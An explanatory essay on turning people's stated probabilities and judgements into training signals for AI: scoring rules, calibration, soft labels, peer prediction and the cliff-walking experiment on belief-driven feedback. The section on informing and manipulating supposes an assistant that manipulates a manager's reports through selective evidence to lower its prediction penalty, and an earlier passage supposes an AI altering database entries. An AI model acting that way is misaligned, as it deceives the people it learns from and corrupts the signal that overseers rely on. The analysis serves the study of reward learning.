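# Learning a person's subjective probabilities, and how far self-reports can be trusted as training signals

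## How a person's probabilities become a training signal

A subjective probability, or credence, is how likely a particular person thinks something is, written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is sure that a delivery will arrive tomorrow has a credence of 1 that it will, and someone who thinks it as likely as not has a credence of 0.5. Developers rely on these probabilities, explicitly or not, whenever they train an AI system on what people say. A forecasting model may learn from the odds people state. A chatbot may learn from ratings, which depend partly on what the raters believe, since people who mark an answer as helpful usually think it is true.

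In both cases, the system has access only to a self-report, not to the belief itself. A self-report is what a person says about their own belief, preference or satisfaction. The system then learns from a training signal, which is the recorded number or label that it adjusts itself to match or increase. How well that signal tracks the truth depends on the person, how they are asked, and what happens to their answer afterwards.

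### Asking and betting

The easiest way to measure a person's credence is to ask for it. But an accurate answer takes some effort, and a person who gains nothing from accuracy has little reason to make the effort. Philosophers and economists have therefore looked for measures that give the person something to gain or lose.

The classic way to measure a person's credence is with a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the delivery arrives tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If a person would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 70p, their credence that the delivery will arrive is 0.7. The probability theorist Bruno de Finetti defined subjective probability as this price, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* recounts. Betting prices also show why credences should be consistent with each other. A person with credence 0.6 that the delivery will arrive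 and 0.6 that it won't would pay a total of £1.20 for two tickets, one on each outcome, that together return exactly £1. Credences that avoid such sure losses are consistent, but they can still be badly wrong about deliveries.

Bets mismeasure belief in several ways. People may bet against their real opinion for strategic reasons, or refuse to bet at all. A pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the price someone will pay for a bet may reflect wealth as well as belief. A bet can also affect the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who stakes a large sum on sleeping well and lies awake because of it. Some prizes are worthless if the bettor wins, as with the million pounds a man in Britain would have won if the world had ended during the solar eclipse of August 1999.

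### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule does a similar job without a market. The person states a probability, and a formula computes a penalty from that probability and whether the event happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls a rule proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the person's real credence, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one.

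The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting and dates from 1950. The penalty is (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a person with credence 0.7, the penalty is (1 − *r*)² with probability 0.7 and *r*² with probability 0.3. The expected penalty is therefore (*r* − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is smallest at *r* = 0.7. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between *r* and *y*, its expected value would be 0.7 − 0.4*r*, and the person would minimize it by reporting 1.

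| Report by a person with credence 0.7 | Expected Brier penalty | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

So the absolute error pays this person to claim certainty, and the Brier score pays them to say 0.7.

That result assumes a person who cares only about the average penalty. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show how it fails when the person is risk-averse. In their example, an analyst believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75 and earns 100 points minus 100 times the Brier penalty. Reporting 0.75 earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25 by the analyst's own probabilities. Reporting 0.5 earns 75 either way. An analyst who is risk-averse enough will prefer the certain 75 and report 0.5 instead of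 their actual belief.

Economists address this with the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. In theory, anyone who wants the prize should then report honestly, however cautious they are. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule on students in Pittsburgh. They told participants the exact probability that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one and asked them to report it. When participants could see the incentives in numbers, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% when they were told only that honesty gave the best chance of winning. False reports also tended to shift towards 50% when participants could see the numbers.

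A likely reason is that participants gain very little from honesty under this rule. Someone who should say 0.8 but says 0.7 lowers their overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, and in return gets a much better chance if the less likely urn comes up. Earlier studies that Danz and colleagues cite found that incentives of this kind generally work better than none, but a proof that a rule is proper can't replace a test on people.

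The theory of proper scoring rules is based on the assumption that a forecaster tries only to minimise the average penalty. A learning algorithm meets this assumption more easily than a person does, because developers can build it to do nothing else. Proper scoring rules are therefore widely used as training objectives for machines.

### Calibration

A person is calibrated if their stated probabilities agree with frequencies, so that events they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a forecaster hasn't made a mistake when a single event they gave 70% doesn't happen. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that about 30% of such events should not happen if the forecasts are calibrated.

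A person can also be well calibrated without knowing much. Suppose 60% of a warehouse's deliveries arrive on time. A manager who says 0.6 every morning is perfectly calibrated, and her average Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A colleague who can tell good days from bad says 0.9 on half of the days and 0.3 on the others, and deliveries arrive on time at those rates. He is calibrated too, but his average penalty is only 0.15, because the Brier score also measures refinement, which is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. *PredictaBoard* (2025) uses the Brier score for this reason to assess predictions of whether a language model will answer correctly.

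### Reports or outcomes as the target

Now suppose the manager says 0.9 every morning, but only 60% of deliveries arrive on time. A developer who wants a model to estimate the probability of an on-time delivery can train it on either her reports or the actual outcomes. With the same squared penalty, the model learns 0.9 from her reports and 0.6 from the outcomes, so even a model that fits one target as well as possible can be 30 percentage points off the other.

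The right number depends on the use. A system that orders spare stock needs the real frequency, 0.6. A system that predicts or interprets the manager's decisions needs 0.9, because she acts on what she expects. If it assumed that she knew the real frequency, it might infer from her ordering no spare stock that she doesn't mind running out. A system meant to warn her that she is too optimistic needs both numbers.

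Outcomes seem the obvious training target when the aim is to forecast, and developers use them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used a version of the Brier score to train language models to state their confidence in their own answers, with each answer's correctness as the target. For one small Llama model, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on the kind of questions used in training. The improvement was smaller on four other sets of questions. The choice of scoring rule also matters, even among strictly proper rules. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five of them and found that training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, while training on a logarithmic penalty gave the best calibration.

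Outcomes are a noisy training signal. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the real target as a hidden probability that we observe only as an outcome of 0 or 1. For a single event, a sensible human forecast is usually much closer to the hidden probability than the outcome is. With many similar events, outcomes are the better signal because their noise averages out.

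In the warehouse example, the average of *n* outcomes typically misses 0.6 by about √(0.24/*n*), which is 0.49 for one delivery and 0.05 for a hundred. The manager's reports are off by 0.3 no matter how many she gives, so the average of just three deliveries is typically more accurate. If a forecaster were off by only 0.05, it would take about a hundred comparable events for the average outcome to be more accurate, and there haven't been that many presidential elections.

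Developers can also combine people's probabilities with actual outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* describes a system by Halawi and colleagues that used prices from a prediction market, where people trade bets on events. The system accepted any forecast that was within 15 percentage points of the market price, in the direction of the actual outcome. If the market stood at 60% and the event happened, anything from 60% to 75% counted as correct. Including the outcome helps because a model that learns from market prices alone has little chance of becoming better than the market.

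For many questions, there is no outcome to use, so people's reports are the only data. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) classifies the reasons. Only the patient knows whether a drug made them feel sick. Nobody observes what would have happened under a policy that a government rejected. A forecast for the next century will resolve after everyone involved has died, and an expert on global catastrophes can't expect to collect a reward after one.

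Some schemes try to keep people honest by comparing their answers with each other's. The simplest rewards agreement, so a person who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph will do better to write just "lynx", as others will. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such schemes and found sparse, weak evidence that they work, mostly because participants can't follow how their answers lead to rewards. Checking a few answers at random is more promising. If researchers forecast whether ten studies will replicate and know that someone will repeat at least one of them, a proper scoring rule still favours honesty on all ten.

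### From judgements to a policy

Most people who train AI systems never state a probability. They make judgements, which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses to shape the system's behaviour. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes the basic procedure. Developers first ask people many questions about which of two actions or answers is better. They then use the replies to train a reward model, which predicts what people would say about cases they haven't seen and expresses this as a score. Finally, they train the system's policy, its way of choosing actions, to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

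People's beliefs affect the training signal when they judge which response is better, because that judgment depends on what they think is true as well as what they value. A person who prefers one piece of medical advice to another may like its tone, or may think that the drug it recommends works. The reward model receives only the choice, not the reason for it. If people commonly believe that a useless drug works, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will give high scores to advice recommending it, and the policy will learn to give that advice.

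### Where a report can part from the truth

Follow one of the manager's reports on its way into a training set. Deliveries arrive on time 60% of the time, and she believes the figure is 0.9. That difference of 0.3 is her belief error. Asked for a number, she says 0.8, because she doesn't want to look foolish if a lorry breaks down. The difference between what she believes and what she says, here −0.1, is a reporting error. Then a fault in the software, or an AI system with access to the database, changes the entry to 1.0. This is corruption of the recorded signal, and it adds another 0.2. The training signal ends up 0.4 above the frequency:

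1.0 − 0.6 = (0.9 − 0.6) + (0.8 − 0.9) + (1.0 − 0.8)

Better information might fix the first error, better questions or incentives the second, and a secure database the third. But the recorded number reflects only the sum of the errors, which can cancel out. If she had cautiously said 0.6 and nobody had changed the entry, her report would have looked perfect even though her belief was just as wrong.

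Separating these errors takes extra data. Researchers can measure the total error where there are outcomes, and they can detect tampering by comparing the record with an independent copy of what the person said. Belief error and reporting error are the hardest to tell apart, because nobody can look up the person's credence. This is why Danz and colleagues gave their participants a known probability to report. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer the belief from what people say and do.

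### Informing and manipulating

An AI system that talks to the people it learns from can also change their beliefs, and often it should. If an assistant shows the manager last year's delivery records and her credence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it has informed her. Manipulation means changing what a person believes or says by means that don't depend on whether it is true. One useful test is whether the same method would have worked as well for a false claim. Honest records move her to 0.6 only because 60% of deliveries came on time, whereas flattery or repetition could have moved her to any number.

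Selective evidence is a less clear-cut case of manipulation. An assistant that shows her only the deliveries that arrived on time tells her nothing false. But it could compile such a list for almost any supplier, good or bad, so by this test it manipulates her. An assistant can do this without intending to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that a system trained on human judgements may have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people call best, and may learn to give answers that sound plausible but are wrong.

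Whether the assistant benefits from manipulating the manager depends on what it is trained to predict. Suppose it gets a better score the more closely it predicts her reports. If it can talk her into saying 1.0 every morning, it can predict 1.0 and never incur a penalty, even though 40% of the deliveries are still late. If it were scored against the deliveries instead, predicting 1.0 would give it an average Brier penalty of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for predicting 0.6.

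## Models trained on people's stated probabilities

The most direct way to learn what people believe is to collect the probabilities they state and train a model to reproduce them. If nobody tries to influence the people or tamper with the record, the training signal can differ from the truth only because of belief error and reporting error.

### Soft labels

Most datasets for training classifiers give each item a single answer, or hard label. A photograph might be labelled "truck", for example, with no record of whether the labeller hesitated. A soft label spreads probability over the possible answers, such as 0.7 for truck and 0.3 for car.

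Developers usually fit a model to soft labels with a penalty called cross-entropy:

−Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ

*p*ₖ is the label's probability for answer *k*, and *q*ₖ is the model's. For the truck above, a model that matches the label's 0.7 and 0.3 has a penalty of 0.61. One that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a penalty of 0.76, and one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a penalty of 1.39. The penalty can't fall below 0.61 because the label is uncertain. The excess over that minimum, 0.15 for the second model, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another.

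When several people label the same photograph, a model fits their labels best by predicting the average. If one person gives a 0.9 probability that it shows a truck and another gives 0.5, the model learns 0.7, which neither of them believes.

The usual way to make soft labels is to ask many people for one answer each and count the answers. This can lose the uncertainty that soft labels are meant to capture. If every annotator thinks a photograph is 51% likely to show a truck and 49% likely to show a car, they will all answer "truck", and the count will give a soft label of 100% truck. Collins, Bhatt and Weller therefore asked each annotator for probabilities in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022).

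The researchers recruited 248 people in the United States to label 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. They chose most of the images because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. For each image, a person named the most likely category and its probability, could do the same for a second category, and ticked any they considered definitely wrong. If someone said 70% truck and 20% car, the researchers divided the remaining 10% among the categories the person hadn't ruled out.

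Collins and colleagues found that probabilities from about six people per image were about as useful for training image classifiers as single answers from about 51 people per image, which an earlier project had collected. They trained three kinds of classifier on each set of labels and tested them on other images from the earlier project. They measured accuracy by cross-entropy, which takes in the whole distribution, rather than by the share of correct answers. Cross-entropy fell from 2.03 with ordinary hard labels to 1.33 with the 51-person labels and 1.37 with the six-person labels. Calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.20 with either kind of soft label.

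The longer questions took more human time in total, though. They took a median of 32 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single answer, so six people answering them spent about 190 seconds per image, while 51 people giving single answers spent about 90.

Most of the improvement over hard labels also seems to come from letting people name a second category, rather than from the probabilities themselves. Collins and colleagues trained another set of classifiers as if annotators had only named their top two categories, with equal weight on each. Cross-entropy was 1.30, compared with 1.28 for classifiers trained on everything the annotators had said, with a margin of error of 0.06 on each figure. The researchers conclude that the probabilities do help.

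Soft labels could improve a classifier both because they record doubt and because collecting several opinions corrects wrong labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects. They recruited 480 people to annotate handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset and ambiguous digits that a generative model had made by blending two numerals. For each image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each of the ten possible digits. The researchers avoided asking for numerical probabilities because people tend to be poorly calibrated when they give them. They counted an "unsure" as half a "yes" and averaged about six people's answers to make each soft label.

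They then trained the same small networks on the original labels, on the annotators' majority answer and on the soft labels. Comparing the first two shows the effect of correcting labels, and comparing the last two shows the effect of recording doubt. These are the results for one network, LeNet, on images that annotators disagreed about. Accuracy means agreement with the annotators' majority answer, and lower KL divergence is better.

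| Digits | Measure | Original labels | New majority | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Accuracy | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Handwritten | KL divergence from annotators | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Blended | Accuracy | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% |
| Blended | KL divergence from annotators | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Correcting labels did not improve accuracy on the handwritten digits, where only about 3% of the labels changed. It accounted for half of the gain on the blended digits, where about a third changed. On blended digits that annotators agreed about, correcting the labels added 14.8 percentage points, while including doubt in them added only 4.0. The benefit of soft labels is clearer in the KL divergence, which fell by roughly half or more when the researchers used them instead of the majority answer.

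Another model had already produced soft labels for the blended digits. Networks trained on those labels were barely less confident on the images that people found confusing, so that model's uncertainty was a poor substitute for human uncertainty. Pavlovic and colleagues used only simple images and small networks, and they caution against assuming the same results for medical images or text.

Agreeing more closely with annotators doesn't always bring a model closer to the truth, either. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that someone who means to write a 7 may produce a digit that most people read as a 1. The original label is 7, because that is what the writer meant. A network trained on the annotators' answers will learn to output 1, and that answer counts as correct in the accuracy figures above.

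### Correcting a miscalibrated annotator

Individual annotators can also be wrong in consistent ways. de Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, take four patterns from psychology. Overprediction means giving probabilities that are too high, and underprediction means giving ones that are too low. Overextremity means giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and underextremity means staying too close to 0.5. They model all four with one formula, in which *p* is the correct probability and *p̂* is what the annotator says:

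*p̂* = *p* + (*β*/*ε*) sin(*επp*)

The size of *β* sets the strength of the error, and its sign sets the direction. *ε* is 1 for overprediction and underprediction, and 2 for overextremity and underextremity. At a strength of 0.3, an annotator who overpredicts says 0.8 when the correct probability is 0.5. When the correct probability is 0.75, an overextreme annotator says 0.90 and an underextreme one says 0.60.

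De Vries and Thierens simulated these errors instead of collecting them from people. They computed the correct soft labels for 17 datasets, distorted them by increasing amounts and trained classifiers on the result. Some classifiers used the whole soft label, while others used only its most likely answer, called a hard label. They also trained ensembles, which combine the predictions of many classifiers. Ensembles trained on whole soft labels gave the best results under all four kinds of miscalibration. Random noise reduced their advantage more than miscalibration did. When the labels had little uncertainty to begin with, ensembles trained on hard labels did as well or slightly better at high noise levels.

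Those results use AUC, a measure that depends only on whether a classifier ranks cases in the right order. That probably explains part of the robustness, because none of the four distortions changes the order of the probabilities. An annotator who exaggerates everything still gives higher numbers to more likely events. When de Vries and Thierens scored the probabilities themselves, soft labels lost much of their lead on the datasets with low uncertainty.

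A developer who knows some of the outcomes can also undo an error that preserves order. Suppose an annotator looks at photographs of parcels and states the probability that each one's contents are damaged. Staff then open 400 of the parcels.

| Stated probability | Parcels opened | Damaged | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 33 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 67 | 0.67 |
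| 0.9 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 |

She is overextreme. A common correction works with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

corrected odds = *c* × (stated odds)*ᵇ*

The developer chooses the values of *c* and *b* that minimize the logarithmic penalty on the 400 outcomes. The best values are *c* = 1 and *b* ≈ 0.5, so the corrected odds are roughly the square root of the stated odds. A stated 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 3, or a probability of 0.75. If she says 0.95 for a parcel that nobody opens, the odds of 19 become about 4.4, and the developer enters 0.81 in the training set.

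This curve applies only to one annotator and one kind of parcel. It would make an overly cautious colleague's labels worse, and a single curve for both of them could hide that either is miscalibrated. Her curve also corrects only the total error, so a system that predicts whether she will send a parcel back may still need the original 0.95.

The correction also needs outcomes, which are often missing where expert judgement matters most. The one real dataset that de Vries and Thierens used contains 717 urine cultures. For each one, a medical professional decided from the patient's records whether there was a urinary tract infection and rated their own confidence. Models trained on those ratings predicted the diagnoses about as well as models trained on hard labels, and they predicted the stated confidence better. But there was no independent record of who was infected, so nobody could check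 whether the experts' confidence was justified.

### Predicting how likely people find a statement

Researchers have applied the same method to written statements. In natural language inference, a standard test for language models, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Hypotheses in the same category can have very different probabilities. Given that a man is singing into a microphone, annotators put the chance that he is performing a song at 95%, and the chance that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium at 0.6%, yet both hypotheses are labelled open in the older dataset. *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the categories with the probability that people give to each hypothesis.

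The researchers collected probabilities for 61,597 pairs of sentences. Crowdworkers saw five pairs at a time, each with a slider, and adjusted their five answers relative to each other. The slider had finer steps near 0 and 1, because people care more about the difference between 0% and 1% than between 50% and 51%. Two or three people rated each pair, and the researchers averaged their answers. They trained BERT, an early language model, to output a single probability for each pair, using binary cross-entropy as the loss.

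On the development set, which researchers use to check a model while they build it, the best version's predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the crowdworkers' average ratings. The average of three new ratings from the same pool of workers had a correlation of 0.70 with them. The model also made some mistakes that no person would make. When the premise was that a race car was sitting in the pits, it gave a 72% chance that the car was going fast, while people had put the chance at practically zero. A version that wasn't given the premise still reached a correlation of about 0.4, so some of the model's apparent skill came from learning which statements tend to get high ratings.

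In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained larger language models on the same data. Their models reached a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.81, compared with 0.71 for an older model and 0.73 for the human panel. Adding probabilities generated by other language models to the training data helped on several other tests but made no difference to agreement with people on this one (0.813 without the added probabilities and 0.812 with them).

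A model can predict people's ratings better than other people do because the target is an average. Three people's ratings reflect their own quirks, which a model trained on 55,000 examples can learn to ignore. But for the truck that two people rated at 0.9 and 0.5, a model that predicted the average perfectly would still be 0.2 away from each person's rating.

### Forecasts by individuals and by groups

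Many surveys about the future question the same person more than once, so they can be used to test predictions of individual answers. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 language models could predict an American survey respondent's next answer from the household's background, its earlier answers and the state of the economy. In some of the 32 tasks, the answer was a probability, such as the person's stated chance of losing their job or moving house within a year.

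The researchers compared the models with a simple rule that predicts the person will repeat their last answer. If someone gave a 70% chance of moving in the last survey and gives 60% now, the rule is off by 10 percentage points. None of the 13 models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, beat this rule on the probability questions.

The models predicted more changes in people's answers than actually occurred. In the four main probability tasks, about 27% of answers were identical to the person's previous one, and the simple rule predicts all of those exactly. Huang and colleagues examined this for two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Both predicted changed answers better than the rule did, but their errors on unchanged answers outweighed that gain. An unchanged answer may reflect a settled belief or just a favourite round number, and a model trained to predict reports can do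 so without distinguishing the two.

Most of the models did better than the rule on numerical questions, such as spending and expected income growth. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.1, reduced the error by about 12%. A conventional statistical model trained on the survey data reduced it by 19%.

More information about a person doesn't necessarily help much. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes tests of "twins", language models that imitate particular people, on survey questions in general, not only ones about probabilities. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1, twins built from detailed personal data scored 0.748, twins built from demographics alone scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The detailed twins' answers correlated better with the real people's answers than the demographic twins' did, but the average correlation was still only 0.197, so they were poor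 at predicting which people would give higher answers than others.

Results for groups look much stronger. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to imitate economists who take part in a long-running American survey. The prompts included details about the economists from public sources, such as education, employer and location, along with the economic data available at the time and the panel's median forecast from the previous quarter. The model then forecast inflation, growth, unemployment and other figures for each quarter from 1999 to 2023, as single numbers without probabilities.

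Hansen and colleagues report that the imitation panel reproduced the typical level and spread of the real forecasts. Its forecasts were often more accurate than the economists', especially at longer horizons. The model might have memorized some of the outcomes from its training data, so the researchers also tested it on 2024, after that data ended. When they prompted it to recall past figures directly, its errors were about 16 times as large as those in its forecasts for the current quarter.

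But this is weak evidence that the model had learned what any particular economist believes. The forecasts became only slightly less accurate without the personal details, but much less accurate without the panel's previous median. The survey also publishes individual answers anonymously, so the researchers couldn't match an imitation economist's forecasts to the real economist's answers.

Averages are easier to predict because individual errors partly cancel out. If a model is typically off by 20 percentage points for each of 100 people, and the errors are independent, it will be off by about 2 points for their average. Errors that the model makes about everyone don't cancel, so it must still be roughly right about people in general to predict group averages well. The cancelling doesn't help an assistant that advises one person.

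### When nobody can check the answer

All of these models learn from whatever people choose to report. When there are no outcomes to score those reports against, researchers can use peer prediction schemes, which compare people's answers with each other's.

The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. It asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The first part of the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

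log(actual share giving this answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. The second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers. Researchers can check these predictions even when the original question has no checkable outcome.

Suppose researchers ask whether a rent policy that a city rejected would have worked. Of the respondents, 30% say yes, but on average they predicted that only 20% would. A "yes" scores log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, while a "no" scores log(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13.

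This favours honesty because people's own opinions affect their estimates of what others think. In the example, people who think the policy would have worked might predict that 25% will say yes, while the others predict 18%. Each group expects its own view to be more common than the average prediction suggests. To each person, the honest answer therefore seems the most likely to be surprisingly common.

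The proof requires a large number of respondents who start from the same assumptions and treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who knows her views are unusual may not treat them as evidence of what others think. The result also holds only if the other respondents are honest. If everyone swapped "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, the scores would be the same. Participants may also not understand the scoring, the problem Lehmann found with such schemes in general.

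Collins and colleagues used a looser form of the idea, asking annotators to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might label each image. They cite earlier studies in which questions like this led to more representative answers. But such questions make it less clear whether an annotator's 70% is her own credence or her guess at the share of crowdworkers who would choose that label.

Even when peer prediction works perfectly, it removes only the reporting error. If all the respondents have read the same misleading study of the rent policy, they can report their opinions honestly and predict one another well, and their scores will be no lower than if the study had been right.

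## The cliff-walking experiment on mistaken expectations

When people pick the better of two plans, correct a route or stop a robot, they act partly on what they expect to happen. A developer can try to infer their beliefs from these choices. This is harder than asking, because a choice also depends on what the person wants, and different combinations of beliefs and wants can lead to the same choice.

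### One route, two explanations

Suppose a woman is planning a route for a robot that has to fetch a cookie. The robot gains 10 points for reaching the cookie, loses 1 point for each step, and loses 100 points if it falls off a cliff. She chooses a 9-step route that stays well away from the cliff over a 5-step route along its edge.

One explanation is that she thinks the ground is slippery. The safe route is worth 10 − 9 = 1 point. The edge route is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points if the robot stays on its feet, but a fall costs 100 points and the cookie, or 110 in total. If she thinks the chance of a fall somewhere along the edge is *q*, and the robot pays for its five steps either way, the edge route is worth

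5 − 110*q*

This is less than 1 when *q* is above about 3.6%, so even someone who cares only about points will choose the safe route if she thinks the risk is 4%.

The other explanation is that she is sure the robot can't slip but dislikes having it near the edge. If avoiding the edge is worth more than 4 points to her, she will also choose the safe route.

The difference matters if the ground is in fact firm and the robot will never slip:

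| Why she chose the safe route | Edge route on firm ground | Safe route | Route that suits her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks there is a 10% chance of a fall | 5 | 1 | Edge |
| She dislikes edges by 6 points | −1 | 1 | Safe |

Standard methods for learning from choices assume that people know how the environment works. A developer who used one here would conclude that the person dislikes edges. If the person was only mistaken about the ground, the robot would keep taking the long way round for no reason.

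### What the experiment found

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether people's feedback depends on their beliefs in this way. Their 211 participants planned routes for Elfie, an elf crossing a grid with holes in it. Everyone had the same goal, which was to get her to a cookie without her falling in a hole. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't find out from watching whether she would slip.

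The researchers showed every participant pictures of both dry grass and ice, then randomly assigned each person maps with one of these surfaces and either a safe or a danger instruction. Participants given the safe instruction read that the ground was stable and that Elfie would not slip, even beside an edge. Those given the danger instruction read that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants then looked at a plan that ran close to the edges and rated how likely Elfie was to slip, from 1 (least likely) to 5 (most likely).

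Each participant then gave three types of feedback in random order, with five maps for each type. In one game they chose between two routes, in another they corrected a route by dragging points on it, and in the third they interrupted a plan by placing obstacles, and Elfie had to replan from there. The researchers scored the feedback by how closely the resulting routes resembled the best routes for slippery ground rather than those for firm ground.

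They used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the instruction's effect on feedback went through the slip rating. This indirect effect is the instruction's effect on the rating multiplied by the rating's effect on feedback. Effects below are in standard deviations, and a negative effect on feedback means the safe instruction moved feedback towards routes along the edge.

| Estimate | Grass pictures | Ice pictures |
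|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe instruction on rated slip risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Change in feedback for each unit of rated risk | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Indirect effect, through rated risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| Direct effect, by any other path | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The average indirect effect across the two sets of pictures was −0.460, with a 95% interval from −0.649 to −0.283. By lowering the perceived risk, the safe instruction moved feedback almost half a standard deviation towards the edge. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of feedback. Developers therefore have little reason to expect that collecting corrections instead of comparisons would avoid the problem, though the result doesn't prove that the effect is equally large in all three types.

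The direct effect was also significant and made up roughly 45% of the total effect with grass and two thirds with ice. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although the instructions only described the ground and didn't recommend a route. A single five-point question is a coarse measure of belief, so part of the direct effect may come from beliefs that the rating missed.

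The indirect effect is also open to objection because the researchers randomised the instructions but not the ratings. Someone who rates the edge as riskier than other people who read the same instruction may be more cautious, and her caution could explain both her rating and her longer routes. Shaheen and colleagues adjusted for slip ratings and routes collected before the instruction, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out. The random assignment provides stronger evidence, showing that people with the same stated goal gave different feedback because they had read different descriptions of the ground.

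It is unclear how far these findings apply outside the study. About 97% of the participants were affiliated with Arizona State University, 81% were undergraduates, and their average age was 20. The two instructions were about as different as they could be, while real misunderstandings are often subtler. The researchers didn't train a system on the feedback, so they showed that beliefs affect the training signal but didn't measure how much harm this does.

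### Why watching for longer may not help

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a system can't separate a person's beliefs from her wants without further assumptions, however many of her choices it observes. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents how much she values each outcome, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes all her false beliefs and biases.

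For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour. So even someone who knew exactly what the woman would do in every situation couldn't rule out any account of what she wants, including that she loves cookies, hates them or doesn't care about them.

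Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, because some of the simplest explanations are useless. One is that she wants nothing and happens to act as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does, whatever it is, and always succeeds. These are short because they contain little besides a description of her behaviour, which every explanation has to include in some form. A realistic explanation needs a lot more detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

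Favoring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a realistic explanation from its exact opposite. A woman who likes cookies and is good at getting them behaves the same way as a woman who hates cookies and is equally good at getting what she hates. The second description is barely longer, because it only adds two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which the opposite explanation is more believable. Alice has a strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. Alice would make the same call in both cases, even though her desires and beliefs would be opposite.

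The first part of this argument is a proof, but the part about simplicity is less certain. How simple an explanation is depends on the programming language it is written in, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments that realistic explanations are complex, and they call the claim a conjecture.

### Adding assumptions, varying the task and asking

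People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as sensible behaviour. They also conclude that a machine would need such assumptions, which leaves the practical question of which ones to give it.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to make very few assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough, because someone who gets cookies in every task might hate cookies and be consistently bad at avoiding them. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the developer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

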